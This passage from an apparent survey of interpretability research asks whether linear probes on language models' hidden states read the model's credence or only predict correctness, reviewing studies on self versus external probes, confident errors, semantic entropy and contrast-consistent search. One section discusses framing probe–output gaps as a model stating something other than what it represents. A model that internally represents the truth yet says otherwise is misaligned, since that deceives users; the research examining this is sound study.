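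The null result within problems is still evidence against the probe on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reading a credence in the eventual answer. That credence should differ between two attempts once they are heading for different answers, and the probe didn't detect a difference. It could still have been reading the model's confidence about the problem as a whole, but then it is odd that this confidence was easy to read after four tokens and almost gone after 32. A defender of the credence reading could reply that the model keeps the information at the prompt's tokens, where later steps can access it, and doesn't copy it to each new token. Probing the prompt's tokens and testing whether later steps use them would help decide this.

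### Signals that remain when difficulty is fixed

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a clearer difference between answers to the same question. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters, and the questions give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens looked impressive beside the 0.515 from token probabilities. But the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps required were enough to reach 0.686. (With labels from the first final answer in each response, the probe reached 0.777 and the token probabilities 0.523.)

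The study then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, such as its length and the number of rules. The results on held-out questions were:

| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored higher within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with a confidence interval of −0.006 to 0.109. The interval excluded zero for only some of the ways the software could divide the questions for training. Within questions, the hidden states had a much clearer advantage, although this result rests on only 73 pairs of answers to the same question. How hard the question is for people, for models in general or for Ouro-RLTT can't explain that advantage.

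The probe may not be reading confidence either. In 78% of all the pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the right answer did in the other response. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so its low scores mostly go to responses in which the model is about to answer too soon. If answering early is a sign of confidence, those are the more confident responses. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens also ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so an outside reader could pick up much the same signal. On GSM8K and on another version of the model, the probe's results within questions were too close to chance to show an effect.

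*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* examines finished solutions to hard maths problems, 144,000 from each of two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier based on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to require a lead of 0.05 before claiming that the probe used information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that. When they removed the effects of solution length, difficulty, problem source and two features of the answer from the probe's scores, its AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72. A substantial signal remained, though some of it could come from other features of the text.

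The probe's mistakes are more revealing. The researchers sampled new continuations from points along each wrong solution to test whether the model could still have reached the right answer. Some problems were almost hopeless from the start, some solutions were recoverable until a step partway through ruined them, and the rest were recoverable at every point tested. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 80% of the hopeless cases, 81% of the ruined ones and 47% of the recoverable ones.

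If the probe measured only difficulty, it should have given its lowest scores to the hopeless problems, which this model almost never solves. But it missed far more of them than of the recoverable cases. The miss rate for ruined solutions was also 12.5 percentage points higher than for recoverable ones after controlling for the initial chance of success, length, answer position and difficulty, though the gap was only 3.7 points for the smaller model. One explanation is that the probe detects how settled a solution is, and a model may look more settled when it has gone firmly down a wrong path than when it could still recover. This would fit the view that probes read credence, but the text might show how settled the solution is just as well, and the researchers did not measure how often their text classifier missed each kind of failure.

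The pattern also depends on how researchers train the probe. The original probe scored a ruined solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. Another probe used the same hidden states, but researchers trained it on wrong solutions labeled with the share of continuations that succeeded. It scored the ruined solution higher only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. Either way, the same hidden states support opposite rankings of the model's failures, and anyone who calls one ranking the model's confidence needs a reason to prefer it that doesn't come from the probe's training.

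## Does a model's own state predict its accuracy better than another model's?

A probe can pass a control for difficulty and still rely on features that any language model would compute from the question. Researchers can check for this by training two probes on the same questions to predict whether model A answers correctly. The self-probe reads A's hidden states, and the external probe reads those of another model, B.

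If the self-probe predicts better, A's hidden states probably contain information about whether A will answer correctly that B's states lack, which researchers call *privileged knowledge*. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a similar standard for introspection. A model with privileged access to its internal state should report on that state better than another model with the same external information.

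### Models that predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison by fine-tuning language models instead of fitting probes to frozen ones. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, to predict which questions they and the other model would answer correctly. The predictor saw only the question and the name of the model answering it, and its forecast was the probability it gave to the reply "yes". The table gives the accuracy of these forecasts, with the AUROC in brackets.

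| Predictor | Forecasts for Llama3-70B | Forecasts for Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% (0.747) | 82.8% (0.732) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% (0.753) | 83.1% (0.763) |

Llama and Qwen predicted Llama's success about equally well, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But prediction accuracy is a poor test of this. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about 78% accurate.

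The AUROCs are more informative. The two models' AUROCs are almost equal for Llama's answers, but Qwen's is 0.031 higher for its own answers. Qwen might simply be better at predicting any model's accuracy. Averaging the self-predictor's lead over both models' answers cancels out any such general advantage and leaves a lead of 0.0125. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the paper. All three averages favour self-prediction, but with about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could easily be chance.

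When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were correct with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Llama itself. Qwen has more knowledge of the material and can detect wrong answers more often, which helped more than any access Llama had to its own workings.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. This version predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a version trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835), so other models' successes and failures help to predict a model's own. But both versions had the same access to Qwen3-8B's states, and the first had eight times as many training examples. The comparison shows that a longer record helps, but it doesn't measure what access to its own states adds.

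Fine-tuning could also hide a self-advantage by changing the states that carry it. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on five models without any training. Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of the other four models' answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, while those models predicted their own with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.72. A large self-advantage before fine-tuning is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still be hidden if Qwen3-8B is a better predictor overall.

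### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues used linear probes on three frozen models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested them on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K, which contains school arithmetic). The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the question, in every fifth layer. For each model, the external probes used the other two models and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions.

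On the full test sets, self-probes had no clear advantage over external probes. External probes did as well as self-probes on maths for all the models, and on factual questions for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's self-probes did slightly better on factual questions, but its hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' accuracy, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

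These ties may mean that no model has privileged knowledge and all the probes use the same public cues. Or each model may have privileged knowledge, and the external probe may use B's. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A sign in B's hidden states that B will succeed is therefore also a good sign that A will succeed, and an external probe can use it to predict A's accuracy as well as the self-probe does.

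To separate these explanations, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On these questions, B's success no longer serves as a proxy for A's. The subsets for the factual sets had about 800 to 2,300 questions each.

They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the subsets only for testing. Retraining on a subset would have undermined the comparison, because B fails on every question there that A gets right. An external probe could do very well without any information about A by learning to predict whether B will succeed and then predicting the opposite for A.

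On this test, the self-probes were ahead on all three factual sets for all three models, and each lead was statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model whose accuracy the probes predict and as another source of external probes. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC lead over the best external probe from another language model, averaged over layers, first on all questions and then on those where the models disagree.

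| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 → 0.023 | 0.018 → 0.034 | 0.021 → 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.018 | −0.012 → 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 → 0.016 | −0.010 → 0.015 | −0.007 → 0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → 0.022 | −0.006 → 0.015 |

Nine of the twelve leads on disagreement questions are significant; the exceptions are all on Mintaka.

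Ashuach and colleagues describe the gap as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is not five points of AUROC but the share of the external probe's shortfall that the self-probe makes up:

(AUROC of self-probe − AUROC of external probe) / (1 − AUROC of external probe).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the shortfall, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the self-probes for the three smaller models scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on the factual sets, compared with about 0.75 to 0.80 on all questions. Thus, when exactly one of two models answers correctly, a probe on model A's hidden state barely predicts whether it is A. Training may be partly responsible. Public cues are enough to predict accuracy on most questions, so a probe trained on all questions gives those cues most of the weight and may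 leave some private information unused.

In maths, the self-probes had no lead even on the disagreement questions. On MATH, the average difference for each of the four models was between −0.011 and −0.004. On GSM1K, the external probes were ahead at most depths, although those subsets contained only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model, while success on factual questions depends on what each model has stored.

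The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. On the factual sets, the gap was about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and kept growing with depth. Models retrieve facts about a person or place in the middle layers, so a trace of successful retrieval would appear at about this point. At their best layers, rather than on average, the self-probes of the three smaller models led by 0.03 to 0.08.

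Another experiment suggests that the probes largely detect familiarity with names and concepts. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the model the sentence "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict success on the original question. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. The part of this familiarity that is private to a model may be how well it knows less famous names.

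### A probe that points the wrong way

The disagreement test removes one bias but introduces another. An external probe that has learned to rely on signs of B's success will be wrong on exactly the questions in the subset, because B succeeds on those questions only when A fails.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300; only A is right on 100, and only B is right on the other 100. Suppose also that the external probe perfectly predicts B's success and uses no other information. Over all 1,000 questions, it predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.79, because the models usually agree. On the 200 questions where they disagree, it gives a high score only when A is wrong, so its AUROC is 0. If the probe on A uses only public cues that are useless on those 200 questions, its AUROC there is 0.5. That is 0.5 higher than the external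 probe's, even though the probe on A has no private information about A.

The real external probes scored well above 0. For the three smaller models, the best of them scored roughly 0.48 to 0.56 on the factual subsets. But a score near 0.5 could result from two effects that cancel out. Signs of B's success would lower it, and useful public cues would raise it, for example if A is better than B at questions about films and the probe has learned this. The published figures don't separate these effects, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from information in A's hidden states and how much from misleading information in B's. The embedding model's probe scores on the same questions would help, since that model gives no answers and so has no successes of its own for the probe to pick up.

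Ashuach and colleagues discuss a related worry: questions that divide the models tend to be harder than average, and the hidden states they produce may differ from ordinary ones in a way that favours self-probes. They reply that harder questions should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' performance fell more. This is a fair reply about difficulty, but the external probes' performance would also fall more if signs of B's success led them to wrong predictions about A. The larger drop is therefore not enough to show that A's states hold privileged knowledge.

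The gap is still evidence that some of these models have privileged knowledge. If neither A nor B had any, both probes would read the same public cues and do equally well, as long as both models represented those cues equally well. Privileged knowledge in just one of the two would be enough to produce a gap in both directions, because it would make that model's self-probe more accurate and its external probe less accurate. But self-probes did better for every pair of the three models, and if neither model in a pair had privileged knowledge, there would be no gap. So at least two of the three must have some.

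On ordinary factual questions, though, another model's hidden states predict a model's success about as well as the model's own do. A probe that scores 0.75 on these questions could get nearly all of its performance from information that other models also have, either shortcuts based on the question or confidence that the models share.

### Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

Researchers have made similar comparisons for other kinds of self-knowledge, with mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on the same records. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a different explanation for such results, which is that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble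 it, and so predicts itself best.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on as many examples of the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. An earlier study of the same two models had found a self-advantage on a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this kind of advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more training to appear when the behaviour is this varied.

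*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did find that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than other models' explanations. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then used the explanation to predict its answer to a similar question. The model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, while explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. Some of it could come from reasoning text that only the model itself had seen, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such text, also had an advantage.

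Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer a question before letting them try. When they compared pairs of models in which one said yes and the other said no, the one that said yes did hardly any better, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. In maths, models' apparent advantage in predicting their own accuracy came from reasoning models that solved the problem while considering whether they could. The study tested only what models state, and their hidden states may contain more information about their accuracy.

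### What a self-advantage would show about credence

If a model has a credence that depends on what it has stored, its hidden states should sometimes predict its success better than another model's hidden states do. The results on factual questions fit this expectation, though the effect is small. This advantage is evidence against the strongest form of the predictor reading, which holds that a probe uses only information available to any outsider.

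But the private information could still be a trace of retrieval that the model never uses as a confidence, just as the iron level in a runner's blood may predict her race time without being her confidence that she will win. A larger gap in predictive accuracy wouldn't rule this out, because the gap measures how well the information predicts success, not how the model uses it.

A model can also have credences without a self-advantage. Suppose someone copies A exactly and uses the copy as B. The two have identical hidden states on every question, so the external probe does exactly as well as the self-probe, and A has no self-advantage. If A had credences before, copying it can't have removed them. Similarly, a chess coach may know exactly how sure her pupil feels about an opening, and that doesn't make the pupil any less sure.

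Different models resemble this case to some degree, because they learn from much of the same text. If Llama and Qwen were both confident about the capital of France and unsure about the birthplace of an obscure wrestler, a probe on either model could predict the accuracy of both. The ties on the full test sets are therefore compatible with the two models having similar credences, and the lack of a gap in maths doesn't show that models lack credences about maths.

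A self-probe could read A's credence perfectly and still do worse than an external probe, because the probes are scored on how well they predict A's accuracy, not its confidence. If A is overconfident about chemistry, a self-probe that reads its credence correctly will overestimate how many chemistry questions it gets right, and an external probe may predict A's results better.

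## What does the probe say when the model is confidently wrong?

Models are usually right when they are confident, so a probe that reads credence and a probe that predicts accuracy give similar scores on most questions. They should differ on confident errors, such as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 runs. A probe that reads the model's credence in "Sydney" should output about 0.95, while a good predictor of accuracy should output a low number.

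A low score is more informative than a high one. An accuracy predictor can give a low score only if something in the hidden state indicates that the answer is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it will score "Sydney" like the model's other confident answers, most of which are right. The score will then be high whether the probe reads credence or only predicts accuracy.

### How the labels set the score

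The training method explains why a correctness probe needn't report the model's confidence. Take all the answers that share roughly the same hidden state h, and let c be the fraction of them that are right. If the probe outputs p for these answers, its average log loss is

L(p) = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].

The derivative, −c/p + (1 − c)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = c, and the loss rises on both sides of that point. The best output is therefore c, or P(correct | h), the fraction of answers with that h that were correct in the training population. A linear probe can't match this value for every h, but training moves it as close as a linear formula allows.

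Losses of this kind come from forecasting. As Hess and Levine (2024) explain in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, a *proper scoring rule* is a penalty that forecasters can expect to minimise by reporting the probability they really believe. The logarithmic score is one such rule. But a scoring rule can only elicit the beliefs of whoever chooses the number. When researchers train a probe, the fitting procedure sets the number using the correct answers, and the language model has no part in this because it stays frozen.

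Suppose 100 of the training questions are about popular misconceptions. The model gives each of its answers to them a probability of 0.95, but only 20 are right. Suppose also that a probe can distinguish these questions from the rest using the hidden states. Outputting 0.95 on them would give an average log loss of 2.41, while outputting 0.2 gives 0.50, so the probe learns to output 0.2. That output is perfectly calibrated on these questions but is 0.75 below the model's credence.

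Now suppose the training set also contains 900 ordinary questions, which the model answers with the same confidence and gets right 95% of the time. If the probe can't distinguish these from the misconceptions, it outputs 0.875 for every answer, because 855 + 20 = 875 of the 1,000 answers are right. With only 100 ordinary questions, it would output 115/200 = 0.575. The model's credence is 0.95 in both cases, and only the researcher's choice of questions has changed.

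If a probe gives 0.2 to an answer that the model gives with a probability of 0.95, this does not show that the model secretly doubts its answer. The labels used to train the probe are enough to produce the 0.2, whether or not the model has any such doubt.

### Errors that resemble recall

In practice, confident errors often come from associations in the training text. If that text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal states differ between errors like this and correct answers.

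They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the person's name to the tokens after it, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, since the model had relied heavily on what it stored about that person. They called the other errors *unassociated*. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and answered the other 3,506 questions correctly.

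The table shows how well several measures separated each kind of error from LLaMA's correct answers, as AUROCs.

| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Probes on Mistral gave similar results, with 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. In a late layer of LLaMA, the hidden states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, unassociated errors scored 0.40 and associated errors 0.002. After refusal fine-tuning, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33%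 of those that led to associated errors.

This limits the probe's use as an error detector. It detects errors when the model has little information to draw on, but misses many that the model makes confidently. Those errors tend to be about well-known people. Associated errors made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular of three groups of people and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

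The result is encouraging for the credence reading. LLaMA gave its associated errors about as much probability as its correct answers (AUROC 0.49). If it is equally sure of a wrong father's name and a right one, a probe that reads its credence should score them equally. The researchers trained their probe specifically to tell associated errors from correct answers, and its AUROC of 0.69 suggests that it found a cue other than confidence. It may have learned, for example, that LLaMA's accuracy differs between dates of birth and names of spouses.

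But a predictor that detects fame could produce much the same pattern. Page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, but were useless for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. Strong recall and high credence usually go together, and this experiment doesn't separate them.

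The method of sorting errors also creates some of the resemblance. Blocking attention is likely to change a concentrated output distribution more than a spread-out one, so the sorting rule probably favours confident errors. This test needs confident errors, but the overlap is therefore little evidence about wrong answers in general. Cheang and colleagues point out that corrupting the hidden states directly, instead of blocking attention, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

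### Right answers behind wrong outputs

An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained correctness probes on the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score.

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on trivia, maths and a set of questions about gender bias. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions. One group with a large gain contained questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. The probe must often have scored a rare right answer above the model's most frequent wrong one.

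All 30 answers were to the same question, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain this result. The result also counts against one version of the credence reading, which holds that the probe reads the preference that produces the model's outputs. If it did, it would have picked the model's favourite answer.

A defender of the credence reading could say that the model holds a second, more accurate assessment that its outputs don't reflect. Orgad and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely text may override mechanisms that favour the truth. The probe may instead have learned from its labels what right answers to trivia questions tend to look like. At the answer token, the hidden state represents both the question and the proposed answer, so the probe can measure how well they fit. Another model might do this just as well, since Qwen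 judged Llama's exam answers more accurately than Llama did. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same 30 answers to an external probe.

The largest gains are also less impressive than they look, because they came on questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Its usual answer to those questions is nearly always wrong, so choosing a different one can hardly lower accuracy. The gain was minimal on questions that the model mostly got right. Still, accuracy rose overall, so grouping the questions this way can't explain the whole effect.

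In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the hidden states of a single answer, the pattern of answers a model gives over repeated attempts at the same question. Across four models, the probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. So the hidden states show much more clearly that a model has no settled answer than that it has settled on a wrong one.

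This is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' main result, although Ashuach and colleagues cite the two papers as conflicting evidence on whether models represent their own correctness. Choosing among samples can only help if one of them is right, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, including wrong answers to questions the model may have been unable to answer correctly.

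A probe that reads a general confidence variable should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on such tasks, the probes rarely beat a simple measure of confidence based on the model's output scores.

### What disagreement between probe and output means

Some researchers have compared the gap between probes and outputs to deception, as if the model represented the truth and then stated something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this idea in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that were already old at the time. They used questions with two possible answers and computed a probability for each answer, once from the model's output and once from a linear probe. They also tried a weighted average of the two. GPT-J's results show how much the probe's advantage varied:

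| Questions | Accuracy of output | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe and the output can disagree by being confident in opposite answers, which resembles deception, or by one being confident while the other is close to 0.5. On the web and science questions, confident contradictions were rare. When the output was confidently wrong, the probe was often unsure, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers.

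The log-loss argument predicts this, because the probe learns from its labels how often such answers are right. To see how much the labels could improve the outputs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. Its outputs then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true or false claims, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on the web questions. So the original probe may have beaten the original outputs largely because only the probe had been trained on the task.

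The weighted average of the probe and the outputs beat the probe alone in four of six cases, which suggests that the outputs held some information the probe missed. If the probe had fully read the variable behind the outputs, combining the two would have helped little.

The true or false claims were an exception. On these, the probe was often confidently right when the output was confidently wrong, although it also made many errors of its own. But GPT-J's output was no better than guessing on these claims, and Liu and colleagues, who used a single prompt for each set, think a better prompt could change the pattern. The confident-error test has this problem in general, because it measures confidence from the output, and with a badly chosen prompt that measure may not reflect what the model would otherwise favour.

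Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied errors that came from outside the model. They planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems, for instance by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. They then trained probes to detect whether the text so far contained a planted error. Across five versions of small Qwen and Llama models, the probes' best AUROCs were above 0.98, and they stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from the training data.

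The same probes couldn't predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues see a dissociation between detecting an error and predicting failure. This is less surprising given that the probes were trained to detect planted errors. Every problem in this comparison contained one, so the probes should give them all high scores. The result is also imprecise, because a failure counted only if the model solved the same problem without the planted error, and the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without the error.

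The study therefore doesn't test the model's own confident errors. It does show that a hidden state can carry clear information about a mistake without that information measuring doubt about the answer. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged 32–39% of the problems, compared with 96–100% before, but accuracy hardly improved.

### Training on the spread of the model's own answers

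If correctness labels pull the score away from the model's credence, the obvious remedy is to use different labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict how much the model's answers vary in meaning. To measure this, they sampled ten answers to each question and put answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the *semantic entropy* is

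H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0. Five answers of Paris, three of Rome and two of Naples give 1.03, using natural logarithms. Kossen and colleagues used a threshold to split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, then trained a linear probe to predict each question's group. The probe takes a single hidden state as input, from either just before the answer or its end, so it needs no repeated sampling once trained.

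Semantic entropy, unlike correctness, doesn't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer. Ten answers of "Sydney" have an entropy of 0, as do ten answers of "Canberra", so both cases get the same label. The log-loss derivation still applies, so the probe's best output is a frequency in the training population, but it is now the frequency of a model behavior, which can be measured without an answer key. Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy should be easier to find in hidden states because it is "an inherent property of the model", whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

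They report that these probes predicted errors on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, though not as well as repeated sampling did. This fits the idea that training a probe on correctness labels tends to teach it cues that work on only one dataset. Orgad and colleagues also succeeded in recognising questions with many different answers, which suggests that the spread of answers is easy to read.

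Semantic entropy is still not a credence in a particular answer. If a model answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the question has a single entropy value, but the model's credence should be much higher for "Sydney" than for "Canberra". Dividing the questions into two groups also discards information about degree, although the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1. An outside observer could also predict some of the spread, since obscure questions tend to draw more varied answers.

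### Training without any labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses neither an answer key nor sampled answers. It takes a claim and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and applies the same probe to the hidden state of each. If the outputs are q₁ for the claim and q₀ for the negation, training minimises

(q₁ + q₀ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₀)².

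Hess and Levine interpret the first term as a measure of incoherence, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The second term penalises indecision. Without it, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss. The second term gives that probe a loss of 0.25 on every pair, while a probe that outputs 1 for one statement in each pair and 0 for the other has no loss.

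This loss has no term for truth or belief. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it also has a loss of zero. Removing that cue wouldn't solve the problem. A probe that outputs 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation when the claim is about Europe, and the reverse when it is about anywhere else, would also have a loss of zero, because each pair of outputs still adds up to 1 and contains a 0. Any yes-or-no feature of the claims could replace Europe. In practice, a linear probe can only use features that are linearly available in the hidden states, but the loss doesn't favor the model's beliefs over any other such feature. Kossen and colleagues also note that other researchers have questioned the validity of unsupervised probes.

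The CCS penalty for indecision also applies to genuine uncertainty, which is a further problem for using CCS to read credences. A credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation is coherent but has a loss of 0.09, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because if the outputs for a claim and its negation add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Hess and Levine propose making coherence a stricter condition by using many related claims and requiring the outputs to obey more of the laws of probability.

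### Which target suits a credence reading?

The most suitable target is the share of the model's own sampled answers that agree with the answer in question. It keeps the main advantage of semantic entropy, since the labels come from the model's behaviour, but it concerns one answer and has a natural scale from 0 to 1. For the 100 recognisable misconceptions, the ideal outputs would be:

| What training rewards | Ideal output on the misconceptions |
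|---|---|
| Predicting whether the answer is right | 0.2 |
| Predicting whether semantic entropy is high | Close to 0 |
| Predicting the share of samples that agree with the answer | 0.95 |
| Low CCS loss | 0 or 1, depending on which feature the probe finds |

This target is easy to confuse with the model's success rate, which Kadavath and colleagues used as the target for P(IK).

The agreement share depends on the sampling settings, because a higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied. It also can't reveal a credence that differs from the model's outputs, such as the hidden assessment that Orgad and colleagues suspect, because the labels come from those outputs. Another model's hidden states might predict the share just as well, so a probe trained on the share would still need the controls for difficulty and the comparison with external probes.

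## Does the model use the signal that the probe decodes?

Even a probe trained on the most suitable target can decode a number that the model never uses. A credence is meant to help explain what an agent does, so if none of the model's behaviour depends on the decoded signal, the signal isn't the model's credence. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the signal inside the model and checking whether the outputs change.

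### How information can be present but idle

Hidden states can hold information that the model doesn't use, just as the tread on a car's tyres shows roughly how far the car has travelled, though the engine doesn't use this information. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer reads it.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (a, c), and the later layers depend only on a. If c tends to be high when the answer is right, a probe with w = (0, 1) will predict correctness well, but changing c will never change the output. Self-probes may detect a trace of retrieval, and the later layers could likewise not depend on that trace.

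### Control tasks

Before asking whether the model uses a signal, researchers need to know that the signal comes from the hidden states and not from the probe's own learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, ELMo's hidden states should not encode them, so a probe should succeed only by memorising them.

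The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same two tasks, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labelling.

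Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task looks up each word's label, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

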